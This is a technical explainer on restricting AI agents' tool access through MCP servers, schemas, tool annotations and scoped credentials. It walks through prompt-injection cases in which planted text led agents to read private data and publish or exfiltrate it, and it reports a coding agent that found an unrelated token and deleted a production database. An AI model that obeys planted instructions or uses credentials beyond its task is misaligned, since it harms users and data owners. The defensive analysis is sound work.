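Other defaults are looser. All seven tools, including `delete_record`, are on unless an administrator turns them off. The switches apply to the whole server, so a shop that wants agents to delete draft orders but not refunds has to use role permissions. The sample commands in Microsoft's announcement grant `anonymous:*` on a table of customers, which allows callers who haven't logged in to perform every operation. Copying these commands for a real database would remove most of the protection.

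Version 2.0 can also inspect the database each time it starts and build the configuration automatically. Microsoft offers this to companies that are comfortable with less abstraction, and in November 2026 promoted a quick way to deploy the server without a configuration file. This is convenient for a trial, but it removes the step in which a person decides what agents may access.

### Google's queries written in advance

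MCP Toolbox, Google's open-source server for connecting agents to databases, can restrict the model further. In the method that Google's *Tools* recommends for applications, a developer writes each query in advance and the model only supplies values. The shop's `find_order` could use this statement:

```sql
SELECT order_id, status, total_cents FROM orders
WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

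With Microsoft's `read_records`, the model can choose the columns, conditions and sorting within an entity. Here it can choose only the order number, and the customer's number comes from the login. Toolbox runs the query as a prepared statement, which is also how Datadog fixed Anthropic's Postgres server.

Toolbox also has a less safe kind of argument, the template parameter, which inserts text directly into the query. This lets the model choose a table or column name, which an ordinary parameter can't supply. Google warns that template parameters permit SQL injection, where text meant as data becomes part of the command, and advises developers to list the allowed values whenever they use one.

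Toolbox also includes ready-made tools that run any SQL the model writes. Google considers them safe only when a developer is watching, for example while building a prototype. Someone who knows only that "MCP Toolbox" as a whole is approved would therefore know little about what an agent can do.

### Making a schema strict

Google's tools can check values as well. According to the changelog that Glama reproduces, Toolbox gained lists of allowed values and numeric limits in October 2025. JSON Schema, the notation MCP uses for arguments, has similar checks, but a developer has to ask for most of them. This is a loose schema for `issue_refund`:

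```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "number" },
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "note": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

It looks reasonable, but it accepts an empty call, a negative refund and a note as long as a novel. The shop's strict schema, now with a limited note, rejects all three:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
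  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received"] },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Every argument in JSON Schema is optional unless the `required` line lists it. If the model leaves out the amount, the result depends on the tool's code, and some payment services refund the whole payment when no amount is given.

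An enumeration, written `enum`, replaces free text with a fixed list of values. It also keeps the shop's data consistent, since "damaged", "broken" and "arrived in pieces" would otherwise count as three reasons in the managers' reports.

The numeric range works only together with the type, because JSON Schema applies `minimum` and `maximum` only to numbers. Without `"type": "integer"`, the text `"250000"` would pass, and the tool might later convert it to a number. Counting in whole cents avoids rounding and makes it clearer whether 18 means dollars or cents.

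A pattern describes the form of a text value. Without the `^` and `$`, `[0-9]{6}` would match any text that contains six digits in a row. JSON Schema also has a `format` keyword for values such as dates and email addresses, but under the current standard it is only informational by default, so many validators don't enforce it.

The 200-character limit on the note keeps the agent from pasting a whole conversation into the payment company's records, but the note can still hold sensitive data such as an address or a card number.

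Rejecting undeclared arguments helps when the tool's code copies everything it receives into a request to another service, where an extra argument could have an effect the tool's author never considered. A nested object needs its own `additionalProperties` line because the outer one doesn't cover it.

Here are four calls, each meant to refund $18 for the broken mug in order 481516, and the result under each schema:

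| Arguments in the call | Loose schema | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|
| Order 481516, "damaged", no amount | Accepts | Rejects: `amount_cents` is missing |
| Order 481516, "damaged", 180000 cents | Accepts | Rejects: above the maximum of 10000 |
| Order 481516, "damaged", 1800 cents, and a `refund_to` argument with a different card | Accepts | Rejects: `refund_to` is not declared |
| Order 481561, "damaged", 1800 cents | Accepts | Accepts |

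In the second call, the model has converted dollars to cents twice. A planted instruction could have caused the third. In the fourth, the model has swapped two digits, so the order belongs to someone else.

### Constrained decoding and validation

Software can apply a schema while the model is writing the call, or after the call is finished.

The first method is constrained decoding. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The software removes the candidates that can't lead to a result that fits the schema. After `"reason": "`, for example, the model can only write "damaged", "late" or "not_received".

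OpenAI introduced a feature of this kind, Structured Outputs, in August 2024 and promised that the model's output would match a given schema exactly. An earlier feature made the model more reliable at producing valid JSON but didn't guarantee that the output fitted a particular schema, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

The promise covers only the parts of JSON Schema that the provider supports. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted at the launch that OpenAI required `additionalProperties` to be false on every object and allowed no optional arguments. Under those rules the shop would have to list `note` as required and let its value be null. At its launch in November 2025, Anthropic's equivalent didn't support numeric ranges or length limits, so it would not have prevented the refund of 180000 cents. Providers change which parts they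 support, so the shop should test whether its current model enforces `maximum`.

The second method is to validate the finished call, which MCP requires servers to do. A server can't rely on constrained decoding instead, because it can't check how a host produced the call. The next call may come from a host that uses a different model, or from an attacker's script that uses no model.

A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification lets a tool's author mark arguments to be copied into HTTP request headers. A marked argument must be a string, integer or boolean, and a host that connects over HTTP must exclude any tool whose markings break the rules. `amount_cents` would qualify under the strict schema but not under the loose one, which declares it as a `number`.

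The two methods also fail differently. Suppose a customer received a plate instead of a mug, and none of the three reasons fits. Under constrained decoding, a model that has begun the call must pick one anyway, so it will record a false reason in a valid call. With validation alone, the model might write "wrong_item", and both the model and anyone reading the logs could see from the rejection that the list has a gap. The shop should add "other" to the list or tell the model to pass such cases to a person.

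A schema can also be too strict to be useful. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the schema declares no fields for a search filter and forbids undeclared ones, so the model could only leave the filter empty or omit it. The user blames GPT-5.1 for leaving it empty instead of filtering by the brand NorthPeak, but declaring a `brand` field would probably have fixed the problem.

In SQL MCP Server, an administrator can publish a stored procedure as a tool with its own name, such as `issue_refund`. According to Microsoft's *Configure custom MCP tools for stored procedures*, which describes the preview of version 2.0, the published schema lists no arguments, so the agent has to work them out from descriptions and a host would have nothing to check a refund against. When an agent runs a procedure through `execute_entity`, the server compares the arguments with the procedure's own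 definition, but that definition normally gives only names and types. The shop would have to write the $100 maximum into the procedure.

### A valid refund to the wrong customer

No schema can reject the fourth call, because the arguments don't show who is asking or what they bought.

The best remedy is to stop relying on the model for facts that the shop already has. When a customer logs in, the shop's login service issues a signed token that contains her customer number. Google's authenticated parameters take their values from this token, and the model can't supply or change them. In the `find_order` query above, `$2` is such a parameter, so a search for another customer's order number returns nothing.

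Microsoft's server does the same with the `policy` line in the support role. Microsoft's *Configure database policies for row-level filtering* explains that the server replaces `@claims.userId` with the value from the token and adds the condition to the query. If the token lacks that value, the server refuses the request.

These policies cover reading, updating and deleting records, but not creating them or running stored procedures. They therefore don't cover most refund tools, which either add a row to a table of refunds or run a procedure that does. An administrator who tested the policy on `find_order` might wrongly assume that it also protects `issue_refund`. The shop has to check inside the refund procedure that the order belongs to the customer. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes how to pass the token's contents to SQL Server,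 where the procedure can read them.

For employees, the server can also connect to the database as the signed-in user. The database then applies that user's permissions, and its audit log identifies that user instead of a shared account, according to Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026). The server does not allow cached results with this setup, presumably because it might otherwise show one user's rows to another.

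A login doesn't prevent order mix-ups when one person acts for many customers. If a supervisor uses the agent to handle telephone calls, her token gives her access to every order, so swapped digits in an order number can still lead to the wrong one.

The shop can then use opaque identifiers, which have no meaning outside the system that issued them. `find_order` would return a long random code with the order, and the server would store which order the code stands for, who requested it and when it expires. `issue_refund` would accept only such a code. If half of all six-digit order numbers are in use, a random wrong number has a 50% chance of matching a real order. A miscopied random code would almost certainly be one the server never issued, so the refund would fail.

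The code also forces the agent to look up an order before refunding it, and a supervisor can see the customer's name in the result. The code gives little protection if planted text can make the agent look up a stranger's order first. `find_order` should therefore require something only the right customer would know, such as the postcode, and the server must still check that the caller may use the code. The agent could also pick the wrong order when a customer has two.

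The shop can treat the amount in the same way. If `find_order` returns a code for each item, the model can request a refund for the mug and the server can look up the price, so the model cannot enter a wrong amount. Partial refunds are harder because somebody has to judge what a chipped mug is worth, but a choice between "full" and "half" would cover many of them.

### The cost of narrow tools

Each restriction makes the agent less capable. `read_records` queries one table or view at a time, so it can't join two. If a manager wants to know which suppliers' products lead to the most refunds, a developer has to create a view or a stored procedure first, whereas an agent that could write SQL might answer in a minute.

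*Data manipulation language tools*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, notes that version 1.7 has no `aggregate_records` tool, so an agent had to read every matching row to count refunds. This is slow and exposes far more data to the model than the answer needs, so the narrower set of tools was arguably worse for privacy as well as convenience. Microsoft published the first stable release of version 2.0, which includes the tool, on 28 May 2026.

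Having many tools can also become a burden. With Google's method, 50 routine questions may need 50 queries, and someone has to review them all when the tables change. The model also has to read the definition of every tool the host offers it. Microsoft avoids this with a fixed set of seven tools, but the general ones have the same drawback as a combined `manage_order` tool, because one name covers different operations. Every update is a call to `update_record`, and `execute_entity` can run any stored procedure, whether it reads or writes. Publishing each procedure that changes data as its own named tool, and turning the general tool off, makes each of those writes identifiable by its tool name.

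It is hard to say how much usefulness an agent loses when it is limited to named operations. Microsoft, which has a product to promote, argues from worked examples in its posts and reports no error rates for either approach. The argument from predictability is still convincing for repeated operations, because a developer can test a refund tool thoroughly but can't test every query a model might write.

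The case for named operations is weaker for exploration, where nobody knows the questions in advance. Microsoft accepts model-written SQL for exploration and development, as long as a person stays in control and mistakes do little harm. It rejects having users approve each query, because most users can't judge SQL and would approve mistakes.

The shop could therefore reserve free SQL for its one data analyst, on a copy of the database without names and addresses. When she runs the same query every week, a developer can turn it into a named tool for the managers.

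## GitHub's MCP server: read-only mode, tool labels and a data leak

A supplier whose server offers named operations can sort them into reads and writes and let users turn off the writes. GitHub does this in its MCP server, which gives agents access to developers' code repositories. Reading can also do a lot of harm. In May 2025, researchers used this server to make an agent disclose private data, and only the last step was a write.

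### Toolsets and read-only mode

GitHub (2026) groups the server's tools by subject into "toolsets". Version 1.4.0, from June 2026, has 20. By default, users get five, which cover repositories, issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to the code), other users, and the user's own profile and teams. Users can also list individual tools by name. The server won't start if a listed name doesn't exist, for example because of a typing error.

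A toolset can contain both read and write tools. The repositories toolset, for example, has `get_file_contents` and `delete_file`. Judging by their descriptions, 16 of the 41 tools in the five default toolsets change something. Read-only mode removes all the write tools. It also overrides the user's other choices, so listing `create_pull_request` by name doesn't enable it.

GitHub can remove the writes this way because it keeps them in separate tools from the reads. The `method` argument selects one of four kinds of lookup in `issue_read`, and either creating or updating in `issue_write`. Removing whole tools wouldn't work if one tool handled both reads and writes, as the shop's `manage_order` does.

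Read-only mode restricts the server but not the credential behind it. GitHub's documentation lists the same permission, `repo`, for reading a file and for deleting one. If a coding agent can run commands on the developer's machine and finds the token in a configuration file, it can bypass the server and write to GitHub directly. As with the database servers, a credential that can only read is a stronger limit than read-only mode.

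In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported that about 17% of users had enabled read-only mode. The rest may have good reason to leave it off, since it removes every write tool and many people install the server so that an agent can open pull requests for them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

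### Four labels for a tool's behaviour

A host that connects to many servers needs a common way to learn which tools write. MCP has had one since March 2025, in the form of tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tool definitions. Four of them describe behaviour, and each is either true or false:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can decide from it |
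|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify anything | False | Whether to skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Whether to check the result for untrusted content |

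A host should by default treat a tool without annotations as one that writes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with external systems.

The defaults suit the shop's `issue_refund`. If a refund request times out, the host shouldn't simply resend it, because the customer might be refunded twice. A label can't entirely solve that problem. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that `idempotentHint` comes with no identifier that would let a server recognise a repeated request. The annotations also give the host no way to ask whether the first refund went through.

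`openWorldHint` is the hardest label to set correctly. The supplier might reasonably label `find_order` as closed because the shop's order database is a closed system, but customers write the delivery notes in it, and a host that trusted the label might not check those notes for planted instructions. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine. It advises treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

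### Whether a host can believe the labels

A server writes its own labels, so a malicious one can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this during the review of the original proposal, according to the Model Context Protocol project. He thought the labels would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, wanted clients to ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

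As a compromise, the reviewers agreed that the specification would describe every annotation as a hint and require clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give the hints.

The cautious defaults make the reviewers' doubts more serious. Since a host should already assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, a label can only give it a reason to be less careful. A dishonest supplier would try to avoid being caught by adding the same `readOnlyHint: true` that an honest one adds to spare its users a confirmation, so a host can't safely relax any check because of a label from an unknown supplier.

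Labels are more useful when the host's owner knows who supplied the server. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels and can correct a wrong one. It can use the labels to decide which calls need approval, or combine them with other information in a rule such as "block open-world tools once the agent has read private data". In practice, most clients treat every installed server as equally trusted.

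Even an honest supplier can label a tool incorrectly, as the makers of "read-only" database tools did, so the effect field in the shop's own registry is a better guide than the supplier's label.

### What hosts do with them

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits for building agents. They used AI coding agents to trace how each program's source code handles an ordinary MCP call under default settings. A second agent from a different company repeated the work for 20 of the programs and reached the same results.

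Of the 41 programs, 32 never ask the user for approval, so a label can't affect whether a prompt appears. Seven do ask, though one of them, VS Code, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, runs a tool without asking if it is labelled either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed to the outside world. Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 programs, because they either asked anyway or never asked.

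Commercial products may use the labels more. According to *MCP plugin*, a feature request for the content management system Payload, Claude's web application uses annotations to group tools and to decide when to ask for confirmation. This is a developer's description, not Anthropic's documentation.

Many tools have no labels for a host to read. Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry in July 2026. They found at least one annotation on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the collection and had put the same four fields on every tool. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotation. Only 3.1% of the full collection were marked destructive and not also marked read-only. The destructive label has no meaning on a tool marked read-only.

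In a smaller sample, tools on servers that run on the user's own machine were slightly less likely to have annotations. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 npm packages at random and got 195 of them to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. On each server, either all the tools had annotations or none did, which suggests that suppliers decide once for a whole server.

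Neither of these counts shows whether the labels are accurate. Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They paired 269 destructive tools from public servers with each of 25 applications. By default, the application would run the tool without a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked for approval unless the labels called a tool read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%. In those remaining pairs, the labels make a destructive tool look safe and its server doesn't ask for confirmation either. When the researchers allowed for destructive tools that their search program had missed, the figure across all 41 hosts and kits rose to at least 10.6%.

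So perhaps one destructive tool in 10 or 20 has a falsely reassuring label. The estimate is rough, because language models classified the tools as destructive or not. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools. In every clear disagreement, they considered an action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, but the models had classified it as destructive. Some of the labels counted as wrong are therefore defensible.

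Following the labels this strictly would also produce many more prompts. Among tools that the search program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the application shows a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Better labels would mean fewer prompts, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that registries could require a tool's description to match its code before publishing the tool.

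### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, people had submitted five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three would each add one label, such as `secretHint` or `unsafeOutputHint`. Proposal 1984 is broader and covers labels for company policies and user interfaces. GitHub and OpenAI wrote proposal 1913 together after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products.

*SEP-1913* would label data as well as tools. According to a summary on the discussion page for *SEP-1862*, a server could mark a result as private, sensitive or possibly malicious, and state where it came from. It could also label each item in a list separately, so a colleague's note and a stranger's comment returned by the same search could have different labels. The labels would stay with the data as the agent worked, and a host could use them to block a later call.

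SEP-1862 deals with tools that can do several things. GitHub's `discussion_comment_write`, for example, can add or delete a comment, so a fixed label has to account for deletion even when the agent is only adding a comment. Under the proposal, the host would send the server the planned arguments and get back labels for that call. The host would still have to trust the server to label the call correctly.

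An interest group led by people from GitHub and OpenAI now discusses these ideas. Its April 2026 charter, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, lets it make recommendations but not change the specification. None of the proposals is on the protocol project's list of accepted and final proposals, whose latest entry is from October 2026.

The slow progress is partly justified. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of proposal 1984 because he couldn't see what a client would do differently after reading the new labels. The Model Context Protocol project has since suggested asking this about every proposal. It also suggests asking whether a label is useful only if it's true. If so, an enforced control such as a permission check should provide the guarantee instead. By these standards, labels on data look more promising than more labels on tools, because a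 host could use data labels to tighten its checks during a session.

### A leak made of two reads and a write

Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, showed in May 2025 what can happen when an agent reads text from strangers. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server with a demonstration account that had one public repository and several private ones. The attack had four steps:

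1. An outsider opened an issue containing planted instructions in the public repository, which any GitHub user could do.
2. The account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent read them.
3. Following the planted text, the agent read the private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request in the public repository that included what it had found.

The second and third steps were reads. The agent's only change was the pull request with its new text, which let anyone on the internet see the names of the private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

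GitHub's server worked as intended throughout. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also attributed the demonstration to prompt injection rather than a bug in the server. The server used the owner's account, so it could open everything the owner could. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the agent used one person's authority on behalf of another.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default. Invariant Labs argues that this offers limited protection because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A host that skips the prompt for read-only tools would also have let the agent read the private repositories without asking. The owner could still have stopped the pull request, but only by noticing private details in its text. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, explains that such leaks are hard to detect because each call looks legitimate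 and only the movement of data between calls reveals the theft.

The model in the demonstration was Claude 4 Opus, which is now old, but newer models can still follow planted instructions. In tests by Yao and colleagues in 2026, a tool that only listed notes returned a list with an added instruction to delete a note the user wanted to keep. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted it in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did in 240 runs. These results are weak evidence about the most capable models, but they show that the output of a correctly labelled read tool can lead a model to make a destructive write.

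### Supabase's account of a similar risk

A company called General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases. An attacker put instructions in a text field of an application's database. When a developer later used an agent to read that field, the agent followed the instructions. As in the GitHub attack, it collected private data and wrote it where the attacker could see it, in this case a database field.

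Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects some of the criticism, saying that no customer has reported a leak through MCP and that the server doesn't bypass the database's rules about which rows an account may see. The second point is less reassuring because the server in the demonstration had higher privileges than an ordinary user. The absence of reports is also weak evidence, since a victim might not notice that an agent had copied a few rows into a text field.

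Supabase is more candid about its own defences. It wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in those results, and tried using language models to detect dangerous text. Both reduced the risk of prompt injection but did not remove it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, a setting that limits the agent to one project, and groups of tools that a user can switch off. It still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, and its firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data.

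Read-only mode would have prevented the leak that General Analysis demonstrated, because the agent couldn't have written the data back. Planted text could still make the agent show private records to the developer, who may well have permission to see them, but the attacker would get them only if the agent had another way to send them out.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together leave an agent open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three can carry out the whole theft on an attacker's instructions, and removing any one of them prevents it.

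GitHub's server provided all three abilities by itself, since it could read private repositories, read issues from strangers and publish pull requests. Few servers seem to combine all three. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorted MCP servers by whether their tools could take in outside text, read private data or reach the network. Nearly 30% had at least one tool that an attacker could use in such a chain, but only two had all three abilities.

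This doesn't make the other servers safe, because a user can connect several to the same agent. The Model Context Protocol project describes an attack that combined a calendar server, an event with planted text in its description, and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. It concludes that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. For example, a tool that searches email is much less dangerous in an agent that can't send anything out.

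The shop's `find_order` already reads private data, and it also brings in outside text if it returns delivery notes. A tool that can send data elsewhere would meet the third condition, so the reviewer's check of the agent's full tool set should include tools built into the host.

A host could make the same check while the agent works. One reader of Willison's newsletter proposed marking each tool by which of the three conditions it meets. After the agent had read untrusted text, the host would block any call that could send data out, or ask a person to approve it. The decision would depend on what had already happened in the session, which the four existing annotations don't record. It would also require accurate marks for every tool.

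### When the read itself carries data out

A tool that only reads can still send information to an attacker. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `get_tracking_page`, which fetches a web page from an address that the model supplies. To fetch the page, the tool has to send the address to the site's server, which can record it. If planted text gets the model to request a page on an attacker's site with a customer's details in the address, the attacker has the details as soon as the request arrives.

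The supplier could truthfully label this tool as read-only because the shop's data hasn't changed. The request would be a GET, which HTTP defines as safe. With `readOnlyHint` true and `destructiveHint` false, neither VS Code's rule for read-only tools nor Codex CLI's rule would require a prompt. Neither label covers where the tool sends information.

Researchers have found this weakness in coding agents. *Takedown* (2025) examined the web-fetching tools of several agents and found one that ran without the user's approval. That agent's context included the contents of open files by default, so the tool could send out any private material in them. Willison also describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Text hidden in an online guide led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting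 a malicious site with its browser.

As with `send_email`, the remedy is for the tool to take an order number and the server to look up the address. This is a minor restriction for a tracking page, but an agent that does research on the open web can't work this way.

An agent can also leak data without a tool call. Willison notes that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can pass on stolen information. If the host displays images in the agent's replies, it may fetch one from an address the model wrote. A tool allowlist can't prevent this, so the host has to restrict which images it loads.

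### What each limit would have prevented

| Limit | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration | Data in a fetched address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Stops the pull request | Stops the agent writing the data back | No effect |
| Credential that can't reach the private data | Stops the agent reading the private repositories | Stops the agent reading the private records | Removes that data from what can leak |
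| List of permitted network addresses | No effect | No effect | Stops requests to sites not on the list |

Read-only mode would have prevented both published leaks, but it would not have stopped the agent from reading the planted text or the private data. If the user had also connected a tool that fetched web pages, the attacker could have used that tool to leak the data instead. Read-only mode on one server therefore prevents such leaks only if the agent's other tools are suitably restricted too.

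A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented the GitHub leak by keeping the agent from reading the private repositories. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub lets users create such tokens. The planted text could still have caused an unwanted pull request, but without any private repository data in it. This kind of limit works only if it excludes the private data. Supabase's setting that limits access to a single project would not have helped in its own case, because the attacker's text and the private records were in the same database.

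A developer who works on several repositories may find separate tokens inconvenient. Invariant Labs considers fixed tokens too rigid and proposes a rule that allows one repository per session. A program compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. The agent can then work on any repository, but can't use GitHub's tools to carry data from one to another. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that product.

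Network limits would not have prevented either published leak. GitHub's server has to reach GitHub, and the agent published the stolen data there. In the Supabase leak, the data stayed in the database, where the attacker read it from a field. A list of permitted addresses does prevent leaks through the fetching tool, if it excludes sites where strangers can collect what an agent sends.

GitHub has since added a defence against the planted text itself. In lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) described in December, the server checks whether the author of an item in a public repository has permission to change the code. If not, `issue_read` returns an error instead of the issue, and the server removes that author's comments from its results. This would probably have kept the agent from reading the planted issue in the demonstration.

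Lockdown mode seems to have gaps. GitHub's list of affected operations omits `list_issues` and `search_issues`, so a company should test whether these still return text from strangers. The list also omits the operation that shows the changes in a pull request, where an outsider could put instructions in the proposed code. A developer who wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public can't use lockdown mode, because the agent has to read those reports. For that job, it is better to use a token that can access only the public repository, in a session with no other source of private data.

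## A production database deleted in one call: write access as a privileged operation

A token with narrow permissions protects an account only if the agent can't find a broader one. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found a token with broad permissions in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's live database with a single request.

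### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, which hosts applications and databases for other companies. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with mismatched credentials. The founder's post on X, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

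1. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database's files.
2. It looked for a token that Railway would accept and found one in the unrelated file.
3. It sent Railway one request with curl, a common program for making web requests. The request contained the token, the volume's ID and the name of the operation, `volumeDelete`.
4. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data.

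Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

The recent data was recovered after Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both men said the recovery took 30 minutes from that point. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

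### Where the two accounts differ

Railway replied four days after the deletion, through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides printed the same command. They also agree that the token had the authority to delete the volume and that the API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, carried out the request immediately. They differ on two points:

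| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every Railway token had full access | Yes, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They disappeared with the volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway also kept separate offsite copies |

Crane's account of the backups was reasonable when he wrote it, because the data had not yet been recovered and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. However, the recovery shows that at least one recent copy survived.

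Crane's account of the agent's reasoning is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action afterwards whether or not that reason led to it. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane relies heavily on this explanation.

The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks changes to code, so the rule's literal wording didn't cover a request to delete a volume at a hosting company. Crane's broader conclusion, that an instruction in the prompt can't enforce a limit, still holds.

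Nobody has established whether Cursor asked for approval before running the command. Crane quotes Cursor's claims about guardrails against destructive commands, but doesn't say whether he had let the agent run commands automatically. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. An approval prompt may have failed, or somebody may have accepted it or turned prompts off.

Some people online blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. His reply describes what he intended, but an agent effectively has every credential in every file it can open.

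### A token made for web domains

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services. It was an account token, the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access, and it covered everything in every workspace the account belonged to. Crane writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production volumes.

A token that permitted only changes to domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane was right that he couldn't simply choose such a token, but wrong that Railway had no narrower ones. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's narrower tokens work only in one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. He mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that act for a user. A staging token would have protected production, but if Crane needed to manage production domains, a production token might still have been able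 to delete the volume.

A short-lived token would probably have prevented the deletion too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane made it, it would most likely have been useless by the time the agent found it.

Separate credentials for reading and writing make such limits part of routine work. Suppose the online shop has a coding agent that investigates faults. Its everyday credential could let it read production settings but change nothing. When the agent needs to delete an old volume, a developer could issue a second credential that permits only that deletion and expires after ten minutes. At PocketOS, this separation would have helped only if it applied to every credential the agent could reach, because the agent didn't use the one meant for its task.

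Railway's MCP server offers some of this protection. The user logs in through a browser and selects which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens. An agent can still misuse an approved tool, and an agent that can run commands can bypass the server, as it could GitHub's. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

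### Why a list of tools can't contain a command line

A coding agent's host typically gives it a tool that runs commands on the developer's machine. The tool's main argument is the command text, so the same tool can list files, run tests or delete a database. Blocking a tool named `delete_volume` does not prevent the deletion if the agent can send the same request with curl.

Approving individual programs doesn't separate reading from writing either, because a single program can do both. According to the documentation for Railway's command-line program, `railway volume list` shows a customer's volumes and `railway volume delete` deletes one. A rule that allows everything beginning with `railway volume` therefore permits both. A rule that blocks only the exact words `railway volume delete` misses five other ways to write the same command, because the program also accepts `remove` and `rm`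 for `delete`, and `volumes` for `volume`. It also misses deletions made with curl.

An allowlist of complete commands is safer, but it must exclude any command that runs code the agent can edit. For example, if the host allows the agent to run the project's tests, the agent can put a request to Railway inside a test. Few coding agents could work under this restriction, because they need to run code they have written.

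The limit therefore has to apply to every program the agent starts. Credentials are one such limit, because Railway checks the token however the request is made. A sandbox, which restricts the files and other resources a program can reach, is another. It could have hidden the token at PocketOS if the file containing it was outside the folder the agent needed. Crane doesn't say where the file was, so it is unclear whether an ordinary project sandbox would have hidden the token.

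The advice to isolate coding agents predates this case. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd (2025) reported losing personal documents after Cursor ran a deletion command on a Mac. A reply recommended letting Cursor run commands automatically only in an isolated environment, and otherwise turning automatic running off or setting an allowlist. Isolation protects files on the developer's machine, but it doesn't protect a remote database if the sandbox contains a production token and can reach the internet.

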